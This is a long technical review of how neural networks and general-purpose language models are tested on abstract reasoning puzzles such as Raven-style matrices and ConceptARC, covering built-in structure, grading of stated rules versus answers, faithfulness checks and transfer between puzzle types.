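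The researchers tested SLOT-DWN on their own matrices, which had one shape per panel, using 5,000 training puzzles per difficulty level. On puzzles with one rule, it scored 94.4% with familiar shapes and 83.8% with shapes absent from training, such as stars and card suits. With three rules, the scores were 80.3% and 70.4%. A Slot Abstractor trained on the same puzzles did better throughout, reaching 92.3% on unseen shapes with one rule, but its reasoning stage needed about 400 times as much computation. Every rule in these tests also appeared in training, and the researchers did not try PGM or RAVEN, so the results are evidence only of how well the models handle new shapes.

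The researchers' control experiments measure how much the designers contributed. The designers fixed the wiring in the first layer so that the same digit from both shapes goes to the same table. When the researchers let training choose the wiring instead, it did not find this arrangement, and the score on distribution-of-three puzzles with unseen characters fell from 84.4% to 67.1%.

Another test measured how often a simple classifier could tell, from the network's internal values, whether a rule ran along rows, columns or one of the diagonals. It was right 67.5% of the time from the shapes' digits alone and 80.7% after the first layer of tables. Filling those tables at random still gave 75.9%, so the wiring accounts for about 8 of the 13 points gained in that layer. Learning mattered more in the next layer, where accuracy was 86.4% after training and 71.4% with random tables and wiring.

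### What predicts success on unseen rules

The study by Shang and colleagues, in which SCL matched people's error rate, can be used to examine how a network's structure helps it. Each row in their simplified puzzles follows exactly one rule, so a network can't find the answer by using a second, familiar rule. The rules withheld from training pair familiar relations and attributes in new ways, such as "constant shape" for a network that has trained on "constant number".

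The researchers compared a ResNet, a vision transformer (which treats a picture as a set of patches), WReN and SCL. SCL made the fewest errors on withheld rules, followed by the vision transformer. SCL applies one shared comparison module across different attributes, so it can use what it learns about one attribute on the others. This design builds in an assumption, but a much weaker one than supplying a list of attributes and sums.

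To explain the differences, the researchers treated the network's internal representation of each row as a point in space. Rows that follow the same rule form a cloud of points. The network confuses two rules when their clouds are close together or badly shaped, and the main quantity is the signal:

signal = (distance between the two centres)² / (radius of the first cloud)²

The full prediction also includes the difference in the clouds' sizes, the number of dimensions in which the first cloud spreads, and the overlap, which is how far the clouds stretch along the line between their centres:

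signal-to-noise ratio = (signal + size difference) / √(1/dimensions + overlap)

If the ratio is r, the predicted error rate is the share of a bell curve more than r standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the signal is 0.5, the clouds are the same size, the first cloud spreads in five dimensions and the overlap is 0.05. The ratio is then 0.5 / √0.25 = 1, which gives an error rate of about 16%. If the signal doubled and nothing else changed, the error rate would fall to about 2%.

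These predictions closely matched the measured errors of all four networks. The signal best predicted which kinds of relation a network would handle well. In SCL, for instance, progressions had the highest signal and the lowest error. The number of dimensions had no consistent effect.

The signal "predicted" success or failure only in a limited sense, because the researchers calculated it from rows that followed the withheld rules. It can explain a result, but nobody could have used it to forecast one before seeing those rows. When the researchers trained SCL to increase the signal-to-noise ratio directly, its error on withheld rules was 16.2%, statistically no different from its error after ordinary training.

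They also found that, as the signal grew during training, the representations of withheld rules moved into a space of about 35 dimensions defined by the 35 training rules. In effect, the networks represented each new rule in terms of the old ones. This should help with a new pairing of a familiar relation and attribute, but it gives no reason to expect success with a relation unlike any in training.

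### The dispute over built-in structure

Supporters of built-in structure point out that people have it too. Webb and colleagues hypothesise that human cognition is optimised for relational tasks. They note that young children can typically learn such tasks from fewer than about 20 examples, while standard networks need thousands. On this view, something in the mind's design must explain the difference, and finding a bias that lets a network learn as efficiently as children do shows something about how abstraction works. Chollet's measure of intelligence also allows built-in knowledge, as long as it is counted.

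Children bring several years of other experience to those 20 examples, so the comparison with them is weaker than it looks. But the relational bottleneck is more plausibly a general principle than most built-in structure, because it also helps with matrices made from photographs rather than drawn by a generator. On these, Mondal and colleagues used the same design with a different component for finding objects. It scored 67.7%, compared with 51.2% for the best earlier network.

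The opposing complaint is that designers build part of the answer into many systems. Eren and colleagues observe that systems combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning usually use a vocabulary that is "declared rather than discovered". The designers specify the attributes or the rules and need matching labels for training, so the systems work only on datasets that provide those labels.

This objection applies strongly to Rel-SAR. Sun and colleagues recognized before training began that a progression, an addition and a distribution of three can all be written as weighted sums, which is arguably the most abstract step in the solution. The objection barely applies to the Slot Abstractor, whose designers assumed objects and comparisons but nothing about size, shade or progressions. People who disagree about the objection are often discussing different systems. Some evidence also suggests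 that designers need not supply a list of attributes. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a relational bottleneck can lead a network to discover on its own the separate dimensions, such as size or shade, that matter for a task.

### Rules outside the supplied list

A good way to tell how much of the reasoning the designers built in would be to test the model on rules they did not plan for. Rel-SAR's formulas are explicit, so a test of it could be specific.

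Rel-SAR's weighted sum can still express some rules that its designers did not plan for. Suppose the values in each row are evenly spaced, but the step differs from row to row, as in 1, 2, 3, then 1, 3, 5, then 1, 4 and a gap. Most people would probably answer 7. The sum *x* − 2*y* + *z* is zero in every row, so the formula can express this rule, but the designers did not list this combination. If Rel-SAR found the new multipliers without further training, the network that chooses them would deserve credit for finding the rule.

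Other rules do not fit. In the rows 2, 3, 6 and 1, 4, 4, the third value is the product of the first two, and no fixed weighted sum can express multiplication in general. XOR does not fit either. For rules about which positions are filled, Rel-SAR uses a separate logical formula, an AND of the first two panels with the option of reversing either input or the result. Such a formula is true for one or three of the four possible input combinations, whereas XOR is true for two, so no setting of the options can produce it.

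Sun and colleagues point out this gap and give a longer formula that includes XOR, but they used the shorter one because RAVEN has no XOR rules. Raven's own test does have such a rule, the distribution of two values. The designers would have to change the formula to handle that rule, so they would deserve the credit for the new abstraction.

Adding new attributes would be a similar test. Rel-SAR's format cannot represent outline thickness, so two candidates that differed only in thickness should get the same vector.

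The Slot Abstractor and SLOT-DWN have no built-in list of rules, so the equivalent test is to remove a relation from training completely, as Li did with progressions, and then score the network on puzzles that use it. A high score would be strong evidence that the network had formed the abstraction itself, because neither its designers nor its training puzzles could have supplied it. The published results for these two designs don't include such a test. In the closest one, the Slot Abstractor scored low on withheld triples, which involve only familiar relations.

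## Testing a single concept in new forms and asking for the rule

Rel-SAR's explicit formulas show which unfamiliar rules would test it, but most networks have no such formulas. Researchers can still pick a concept that a network seems to have, such as "same" or "increasing", and write puzzles that express it in unfamiliar ways. They can also ask a solver to draw its own answer and state the rule behind it, then compare that rule with the intended one.

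### Varying one concept

People can see that a chain-link fence, a high price, an entrance exam and an import tariff are all barriers, although they have almost nothing visible in common. Odouard and Mitchell use this example to argue that understanding a concept means being able to use it in varied contexts, so a test of understanding has to vary the contexts. Their method for matrices has four steps.

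1. Choose a concept that appears in the training puzzles, and check that the network solves at least some ordinary puzzles that use it.
2. Write many new puzzles that express the concept through different attributes and arrangements of figures.
3. Give them to the trained network without any further training.
4. Compare its score with its accuracy on an ordinary in-distribution test.

PGM's held-out splits have a similar purpose, but here the researchers leave the training set unchanged and write the test puzzles by hand, so they can include forms of a concept that the generator never produces.

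Odouard and Mitchell tried this on two networks with high RAVEN scores, SCL and MRNet (the Multi-scale Relation Network). Both score each candidate answer separately, so neither could use RAVEN's majority vote. The researchers trained them on 30,000 RAVEN puzzles from five of the seven spatial arrangements and tested them on 10,000 more. They then wrote 210 puzzles about sameness, in which at least one attribute stays constant along each row, and 80 about progression.

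| Network | Ordinary RAVEN test | Sameness puzzles | Progression puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Four of the sameness puzzles illustrate the range. In the first, every attribute stays constant along each row. In the second, the constant attribute is shade, and in the third it is number and shape together. In the fourth, every panel has one figure inside another of the same shape. Both networks solved the first two and failed the other two.

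The progression puzzles vary in a similar way. SCL succeeded when a polygon gained sides from panel to panel, when several polygons did so in different positions, and when the outer of two figures changed size. It failed when the number of figures changed. MRNet failed both that puzzle and the one with several polygons. Most people would probably notice an extra figure sooner than an extra side, so we would not expect a solver with a general concept of "increasing" to make SCL's error, though this is a single puzzle.

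The scores fell by 21 to 29 points, which is more than chance would explain, since chance could move a score on only 80 puzzles by about ten points either way. The networks still kept a good part of each concept. After correction for guessing, SCL's scores were 57% on sameness and 63% on progression, compared with 87% on the ordinary test.

Some of the new puzzles also require a relation that was absent from training. RAVEN applies separate rules to each component, so no training puzzle has a rule that links an inner figure to the outer one around it. Failing these puzzles shows that the network's concept of sameness is narrower than a person's, but not that the network lacks the concept.

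Odouard and Mitchell present the study as an illustration of the method. It covers only two concepts. They wrote the puzzles themselves, so the scores depend on how many unusual forms they chose to include. They believed people would find the puzzles fairly easy but did not test anyone, so the study cannot show that people's scores would fall less.

### Drawing the answer

A solver choosing from eight candidates needs to know only enough to reject seven. In the three-squares puzzle, someone who has found only the number rule can still guess correctly a third of the time. If they had to draw the missing panel, they would also have to decide on a shape, and a drawing of three circles would show that they had missed the shape rule.

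The puzzles in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) require the solver to draw the answer. Each task usually has two to four demonstrations, each a pair of coloured grids showing a pattern before and after a change. The solver works out the change and applies it to a new grid, filling in the result cell by cell. Grids can be up to 30×30, in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Even a 3×3 grid has a billion possible fillings, so a random guess is very unlikely to be right. Chollet made the 1,000 tasks by hand, so the original set had no generator that could produce a million similar puzzles for training a network.

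In a second small study, Odouard and Mitchell tested a program that had come second in a 2020 competition on variations of two ARC concepts. The program could pick out the colour of the topmost stripe in a grid, but it solved only 4 of 14 variations on "top" and "bottom", such as picking out the topmost object. It solved 1 of 12 variations on "boundary". These are too few tasks to support a conclusion about either concept.

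Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, applied the method on a larger scale. They chose 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different", and wrote ten tasks for each, with three test grids per task, for a total of 480 items. In one task about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they match and only the left half if they do not.

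A shortcut may work for one of these tasks but is unlikely to work for all ten. The researchers acknowledge that a few items have more than one reasonable answer, and that copying the test grid solves a few others.

The researchers recruited 482 people online and excluded 67 who failed very easy tasks or gave meaningless explanations. The other 415 averaged at least 83% on every concept, with three attempts at each item. Many of their mistakes were near misses. One person correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but also deleted the original. On the same item, the best competition program produced a grid with no sign of copying. A multiple-choice test would have scored both answers simply as wrong.

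Drawing has a disadvantage too, because a solver may know the rule and still make a mistake in a large grid.

### Grading the rule as well as the answer

Cognitive scientists distinguish a solver's performance, meaning its score, from its competence, the general ability the score is supposed to indicate. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) scored only the grids that GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that accepts images, described, but they noticed cases where performance and competence diverged. GPT-4V sometimes described the right grid after stating a wrong rule, and sometimes stated the right rule and then got the grid wrong.

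In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised October 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave all 480 ConceptARC items to three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to return a grid and state the rule in its own words, whereas WReN and PoNG had learned to name rules from labels in their training puzzles.

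The researchers presented the grids either as images or as text in which each colour was a digit from 0 to 9. They also varied the reasoning effort, which limits how much text a model can generate while working on a problem, and whether the model could write and run Python code. The human answers and rules came from the original ConceptARC study, in which everyone worked from images. The researchers counted only first attempts.

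They sorted the rules into three grades:

- intended, if the rule captures the concept the task's author had in mind;
- unintended but workable, if it fits all the demonstrations in some other way;
- wrong, if it does not fit the demonstrations.

In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid, and one person wrote almost exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This happened to fit the demonstrations, so it counted as workable, but it led to a wrong answer. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, did not fit every demonstration.

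An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude produced the correct grid, but its rule was to find the digits that appeared least often and return the second smallest of them.

Grading the rules takes some judgment. One researcher graded each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed the doubtful cases. When four graders independently assessed 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed on 84.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70.

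### Accuracy and competence in text and images

At medium effort and without Python, o3 got 77.1% of the items right when they were presented as text, compared with 73.0% for people. It got only 5.6% right when they were presented as images. Gemini scored 66.0% with text and 4.2% with images, and Claude scored 60.2% and 5.2%.

Beger and colleagues report how often each model stated the intended rule, separately for its right and wrong grids. Combining the two gives the share of all items for which the model found the intended rule:

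share = *A* × *r* + (1 − *A*) × *w*

Here *A* is the model's accuracy, *r* is the share of its correct grids that came with the intended rule, and *w* is the same share for its incorrect grids. For o3 in text without Python, this is 0.771 × 0.684 + 0.229 × 0.082, or about 55%. The table gives results at medium effort.

| Solver and format | Right grids | Right grids with the intended rule | All items with the intended rule |
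|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 77.1% | 68.4% | 55% |
| o3, text, with Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 57% |
| Gemini, text, with Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 46% |
| Claude, text, with Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 57% |
| o3, images | 5.6% | 55.6% | 30% |
| o3, images, with Python | 29.2% | 70.0% | 40% |
| Gemini, images, with Python | 5.8% | 78.6% | 23% |
| Claude, images, with Python | 6.9% | 57.6% | 14% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | at least 54% |

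On text versions of the tasks, o3's accuracy was about 20 points higher than the rate at which it found the intended concept. With Python available, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. On image versions, accuracy understates how often o3 found the intended concept. Without Python, it found the intended rule about five times as often as it produced the correct grid.

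When the puzzles were shown as images, the models' main difficulty was seeing them accurately. They misjudged the size of a grid, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. With Python, such errors affected 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. o3 probably gained so much from Python because it could run image-processing code. A researcher with only the accuracy figures might conclude that the models could not reason about the puzzles in image form.

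Claude's results in text do not fit the general pattern. It found the intended rule about as often as it got the right grid, because the times it found the intended rule but got the grid wrong roughly offset the times it got the grid right with a different rule. Some of those wrong grids were wrong only in format. Without Python, Claude's score would have risen from 60.2% to 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in other formats.

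Having to draw the answer also affects comparisons between concepts. With text input and Python, o3 scored 80% on "count", where the answer is often a single short row, while people scored 61%. On "clean up", where the solver has to reproduce a large grid without its stray cells, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%.

The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from the 27% and 7%. The original study collected rules only from people who had drawn the right grid, and the researchers could not grade 19% of those rules. Of the rules they could grade, 91% were intended. If the ungraded rules were similar, people found the intended rule for at least 67% of all items. If none of the ungraded rules were intended, the figure could be as low as 54%, slightly below o3's in text. When people succeed, they do seem to rely on the intended concept more often than o3 does, but we cannot tell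 from the data how often they find it overall.

### Is an unintended rule a failure?

Any small set of demonstrations fits many rules, but the task's author has only one in mind. Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules incorrect. In some areas, such as predicting protein structure, finding patterns that people miss is an advantage. A model that reads a grid as digits also receives the order of the digits, which the author thought irrelevant but nobody told the model to ignore. People might use the digits too if they had to work from the text, but no one has tested this.

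The intended rules work better on new grids, which is a reason to prefer them. We calculate from the figures for o3 in text with Python that its intended rules led to the right grid about 96% of the time and its unintended ones about 55%. But this comparison is partly circular, because the right grid is defined as the one the intended rule produces. An equally sensible rule therefore counts as a failure wherever it gives a different result.

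A fairer test is to change something that should make no difference. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC tasks with ten arbitrary symbols, such as "!" and "&". The score of a later model, GPT-5.2, fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. Only the notation had changed, so about 14 points of the original score depended on the digits. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 had adapted too closely to the usual notation during training and may have used shortcuts based on the numbers. Alternatively, unfamiliar symbols may be harder for a model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help to separate these explanations, because it would remove any accidental numerical pattern but keep the familiar digits.

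Some unintended rules would pass even a test with several new grids. In one task, the solver has to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that fits around it. This works for the demonstrations and all three test grids because a partly covered shape has fewer visible cells. It would fail if the bottom shape were the most solid. An evaluator can see this weakness from the rule Claude stated, but not from its accuracy on this task.

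People also misread ARC tasks, but usually in a different way. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers from more than 1,300 people. For each answer, a language model tried to reproduce the person's grid by making small edits to a program for the correct rule. It succeeded for about half of them. Only 1.7% of the reproduced answers came from a rule that fitted every demonstration, and another 20.9% from a rule that fitted some of them.

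By comparison, when o3 worked from text and could use Python, 52% of its wrong grids came with a workable but unintended rule. The two figures come from different tasks and methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap does suggest that people who get an item wrong have seldom found a complete alternative rule. LeGris and colleagues also found that both people and models tended to adopt rules that were too simple or explained only part of the evidence.

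Another objection is that human concepts of this kind may be the wrong standard for a language model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC tests perceptual abstraction, while science and mathematics depend mostly on conceptual abstraction, which groups things by invisible properties. It adds that leaving language out of the test to be fair to people may make it unfair to language models. This is a good reason not to treat ConceptARC as a general measure of abstraction. It matters less for the narrower claim that a model has a concept such as "inside", because a rule about the digits that stand for colours doesn't use that concept.

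### Whether stated rules are faithful

Grading rules is useful only if a solver's stated rule is related to how it reached the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, even if the grid was wrong. The rule matched the grid for 92% to 98% of the answers in text, depending on the model, and for 94% to 97% in images.

These figures are reassuring, but a model could produce a grid by some other process and then describe the result accurately. So could the people in the study, who wrote their explanations after solving the item. The check can catch a stated rule unrelated to the answer, but it cannot confirm that the solver followed that rule.

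The rule a model states may also describe only that attempt. When the researchers gave each model the same 48 items three times, it stated the intended rule about equally often each time, but its rules for an item received the same grade all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. It is therefore safer to report how often a model finds the intended rule than to say that it has or lacks a concept.

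Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could use a rule in more than one way. They used 400 of ARC's public tasks. As well as drawing the usual answer, a model had to do five things with the same rule, each in a separate session:

- write a program that carries it out;
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
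- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The five models drew the right grid in 63% to 89% of tasks but passed all five of the other tests in only 21% to 58%. Part of the drop comes from requiring five passes at once. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The other tests also changed the models' ranking. Kimi K2.5 drew the right grid least often, in 63.4% of tasks, but passed all five other tests in 38.6%. MiniMax M2.5 drew the right grid in 72.9% of tasks but passed all five in only 20.6%.

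Some models also wrote a correct program for a task and then, in another session, accepted a pair of grids that the program would have rejected. Such mistakes cannot come from applying a wrong rule consistently. But each session started afresh, so the model had to work out the rule again, and it may have succeeded in one session and failed in the other. Researchers could test whether a model can follow a rule it has stated by giving it its own program and asking it to judge the pairs.

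### Ten items for every rule

ConceptARC has only three test grids per task, which makes it hard to tell whether a solver has found a reliable rule or got lucky. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation on them. For example, turning the objects inside a rectangle green makes a task about "inside and outside", and selecting the objects above the rectangle instead makes one about "above and below". They generated 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and checked all 1,600 tasks by hand.

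The researchers tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial ones. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the items right. It solved at least one of the ten items in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

If the model always solved either all ten items in a task or none, it would solve all ten in about 63% of tasks. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each item, it would solve all ten in about 1%. The actual figure, 23%, lies between the two, so the model seems to have a dependable rule for some tasks and a partial or unreliable one for many others. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain many of the failures, because in 69% of tasks at least one of the models tested solved each of the ten items.

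Concepts that involve comparing objects were among the hardest. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on "center" and 73% on "above and below", but 40% on "order" and 36% on "same and different". SCL and MRNet had also had trouble with sameness, although these tasks are quite different from RAVEN's.

Part of the problem may be too little evidence about the rule. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the demonstrations from all 1,600 tasks. It solved all ten items in 2% of tasks when trained on three demonstrations per task, and in 58% when trained on 24. Because VARC had trained on every task in the test, this result shows that it learned many separate rules well, but not that it could work out a new rule from a few examples.

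### Looking for the rule inside the network

Researchers can also look for abstractions in a network's internal representations instead of relying on what it states. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's representations just after it had read a task's demonstrations. They compared three tasks at a time, two with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one with a different operation. They measured how often the two matching tasks had the more similar representations, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

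In the layer where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for operations. Grouping the tasks by ConceptARC's concepts instead gave 64.5%. The result for operations fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared only tasks that looked much alike, so it does not come mainly from visual resemblance. The model appears to have abstractions that cover many tasks, but they correspond more closely to "move" or "recolour" than to "inside" or "above". The finding is a correlation and does not show that the model uses these representations to solve the tasks. The researchers suggest altering the representations to see whether the model's answers change.

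VARC makes this kind of study easier because it stores each task's rule as a separate list of 512 numbers, which guides the rest of the network. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) froze the rest of a trained VARC and adjusted only this list for each new task. In a simple set of tasks with 15 possible rules, such as moving a cell to the left or enlarging it, a basic classifier then identified the rule from the list every time. When they adjusted the whole network at once, as is normal for VARC, the classifier was right 11% of the time, close to the 7% expected from guessing. A network can therefore solve a task without storing its rule in a form that researchers can find.

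The stored rules had the same limit that Barrett and colleagues found with PGM. In tasks that moved a cell by different distances, VARC could handle new rules between those it was trained on, but not rules outside that range.

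## Testing whether the skill carries over to other tasks

The checks so far tested each solver on one kind of puzzle, even when the puzzles took unfamiliar forms. Psychologists, however, treat a person's score on Raven's test as evidence of how well that person will do on quite different tasks. In her 2021 review, Mitchell states that the networks with high scores on matrices "are unable to transfer any of these skills to any other task", but she cites no experiment that tested for such transfer.

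Two researchers published a small counterexample in 2019, and later experiments have added others. Nearly all involve tasks that look a lot like the training puzzles.

### What counts as transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three procedures:

- Direct reuse: they train a network on matrices, then test it on a new task without changing its weights.
- Fine-tuning: they train a network on matrices, then train it further on examples of the new task before testing it.
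- Retraining: they keep only the network's design, reset its weights to random values and train it on the new task from scratch.

Retraining a network from scratch on other tasks shows whether its design suits several tasks, but not whether a skill carried over, because the reset erases everything the network learned from matrices. Testing whether the skill carried over requires either using the trained network directly on another task or fine-tuning it.

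Reusing a matrix network directly on another task often fails for a trivial reason. Many of these networks have a layer with exactly nine places for panels, so they can't take a puzzle with six. Mitchell's statement was literally true of these networks, but only because of their input shape.

For fine-tuning, the natural measure is

transfer gain = accuracy on the new task with prior training − accuracy on the new task without it

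The test should compare two networks that have the same design and train on the same examples of the new task, where only one has first trained on matrices. Suppose there are only 500 training puzzles of the new kind. If the network that starts the new task from random weights solves 52% of the test puzzles and the one that first trained on matrices solves 68%, the transfer gain is 16 percentage points.

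Now suppose the researcher has 50,000 training puzzles, and the two networks score 93% and 94%. The gain is only one point, although the second network learned just as much from the matrices as before. A small training set therefore makes a more sensitive test. The gain can also be negative if what the network learned from the matrices interferes with the new task.

### Results that only look like transfer tests

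WReN scored 62.6% on PGM and only about 15% on RAVEN, but these scores don't measure transfer, because Zhang and colleagues trained a fresh copy of WReN on RAVEN. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of training data, since PGM's training set is almost 30 times as large. In *One Self-Configurable Model to Solve Many Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2023) trained WReN on only 42,000 PGM puzzles, the same number as in RAVEN's training set, and it scored 25.1%.

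The same caution applies to PoNG's successes outside matrices. In their 2025 paper, Małkiński and Mańdziuk tested PoNG on two kinds of visual analogy. The first uses drawings in a grid of two rows and three columns. The top row shows a relation in one attribute, such as shape type, and the solver must complete the bottom row so that it shows the same relation in another attribute, such as line type. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) explains that these puzzles are hard to solve by a shortcut because every wrong answer also completes the bottom row according to some relation. The solver therefore has to find the answer whose relation matches the top row.

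PoNG averaged 84% across five splits of these analogies, where guessing gives 25%, but it had trained from scratch on 600,000 of them for each split. It reached 81% when the bottom row used shape colour, an attribute it had never seen there in training, yet it scored at chance on PGM's shape-colour split. Analogy training rewards a network for applying a relation to a different attribute within a puzzle, which PGM's training never requires. A network's ability to generalise may therefore depend as much on its training task as on its design.

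In the second kind of analogy, the model sees photographs A, B and C and must choose which of four pictures relates to C as B relates to A. PoNG averaged 91.8% when the wrong answers were random and 69.5% when they were difficult. The researchers replaced the part of PoNG that processes pictures with a network already trained on a large photograph collection, then trained the rest from scratch on 150,000 analogies, again without any matrices. An image network of the same type with no analogy training scores 86.0% and 50.3%, so general knowledge of photographs accounts for most of PoNG's success with the random wrong answers. To test for transfer, the researchers could first train PoNG's reasoning layers on I-RAVEN, then see whether those layers need fewer photograph analogies.

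### Moving trained networks to other puzzles

The survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk describes the 2019 counterexample, in which Mańdziuk and Żychowski applied a model trained on matrices to odd-one-out puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver picks the panel that differs from the rest. According to the survey, the two sets of puzzles had similar pictures.

The 2023 study by Małkiński and Mańdziuk is much larger. They designed a layer that handles inputs of different shapes by storing one large grid of weights and averaging it down to the size each puzzle needs, such as 3×3 for a matrix or one row of five for an odd-one-out puzzle. They used it in a new network, SCAR, and in a version of SCL. They also tried a simpler version of SCL that ignores the surplus weights when a puzzle has fewer than nine panels.

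Odd-one-out puzzles have no gap to fill, so the researchers had the network set aside each panel in turn and score how well the remaining ones belong together. Its answer is the panel whose removal leaves the best-matched set.

The first round of training used about 85,000 matrices from three collections. In some tests, it also included 42,000 of the drawn analogies. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on either 42,000 analogies or 600 odd-one-out puzzles. Each cell below gives the accuracy without the first round, then with it.

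| Network | From matrices to analogies | From matrices to odd-one-out | From matrices and analogies to odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | 73.6% → 83.3% | 65.6% → 65.4% | 65.6% → 65.5% |
| Recurrent network | 88.1% → 88.1% | 51.2% → 55.9% | 51.2% → 55.3% |
| SCL with the averaging layer | 92.6% → 93.6% | 63.1% → 65.4% | 63.1% → 75.5% |
| SCL ignoring surplus weights | 93.4% → 93.4% | 66.2% → 79.6% | 66.2% → 81.3% |
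| SCAR | 92.9% → 93.0% | 86.7% → 88.6% | 86.7% → 89.0% |

The transfer gains range from −0.2 to 15.1 points. SCL and SCAR had little room to improve on the analogies because 42,000 training examples were enough without transfer. The odd-one-out results are more informative, but the test has only 200 puzzles, so SCAR's gain of about two points is only about four puzzles. At SCL's level of accuracy, the choice of test puzzles could by chance produce a difference of up to about nine points, which is too small to explain SCL's gains of 12 to 15 points.

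Mitchell's statement is therefore too strong. Training a network to do very well on matrices can help it learn a different kind of puzzle. The benefit depends heavily on the network, though. On the odd-one-out puzzles, a network's design mattered more than its prior training, since SCAR with no prior training beat every pretrained version of WReN and SCL. The study also fine-tuned every network before testing it, so it provides no evidence that the skill carries over without further training.

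In another experiment, the first round of training mixed several collections, including the one the network would later be trained and tested on. SCL then scored 69.6% on the PGM puzzles, up from 51.1%, and 96.2% on a collection with only 660 training matrices, up from 83.4%. Some of the gain may come from training twice on the target puzzles. Not every network improved. The recurrent network's accuracy on I-RAVEN fell from 38.9% to 27.8% when the first round included analogies, and WReN gained almost nothing on PGM or RAVEN from training on both.

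### Training general-purpose models on puzzles

Since 2025, several teams have tested transfer in another way, by using reinforcement learning to give a language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, extra training on puzzles. The model writes several solutions to each puzzle, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better solutions more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below. Training uses these differences to adjust the model's weights.

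The teams then test the model on other tasks, usually without further training, so this is direct reuse. The baseline is the same model before puzzle training. It has already learned from a vast amount of text, and often from images, so the gain measures what the puzzles add to its existing abilities. The five studies below all trained small open-weight models with two to eight billion weights. None tested what carries over from training on standard 3×3 matrices, so they bear on Mitchell's statement only indirectly.

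The puzzles in *VisualSphinx* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to Raven's format. The researchers used language models to turn visual questions from China's civil service examination into 40,000 rules, then generated puzzles from the rules. Each puzzle shows a sequence of four pictures and a choice of answers for the fifth. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, on 10,000 of these puzzles.

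The larger model's score rose from 29.3% to 55.9% on new puzzles from the same generator, and from 20.0% to 25.9% on RAVEN. The smaller model's RAVEN score rose from 13.2%, about chance, to 18.3%. Some of the skill seems to have carried over from sequences to matrices, but the larger model gained less than a quarter as much on RAVEN as on the training format, and both models stayed far below the students' 84.4%. The researchers trained each model only once. They also used the original RAVEN, whose candidate answers contain clues to the correct one, so part of the gain could come from using those clues slightly better.

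*SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 20 kinds of visual puzzle and withheld five others for testing. It reports that accuracy improved on the withheld kinds and on outside tests of visual reasoning. One withheld puzzle is quite like a matrix, with a separate arithmetic progression in each column of a grid. But the training set included ordinary arithmetic progressions, so this puzzle differed only slightly from what the models had already seen.

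*PuzzleCraft* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025) reports a more discouraging result with three puzzles made from photographs. The model had to put shuffled tiles back in order, find the patch missing from a picture, or work out how far a picture had been rotated. The columns give accuracy on each puzzle.

| Training puzzles | Jigsaw | Missing patch | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 21.2% | 53.3% |
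| Jigsaw | 36.7% | 21.7% | 33.9% |
| Missing patch | 17.9% | 62.6% | 51.8% |
| Rotation | 25.6% | 20.9% | 70.8% |
| All three | 36.8% | 48.6% | 83.2% |

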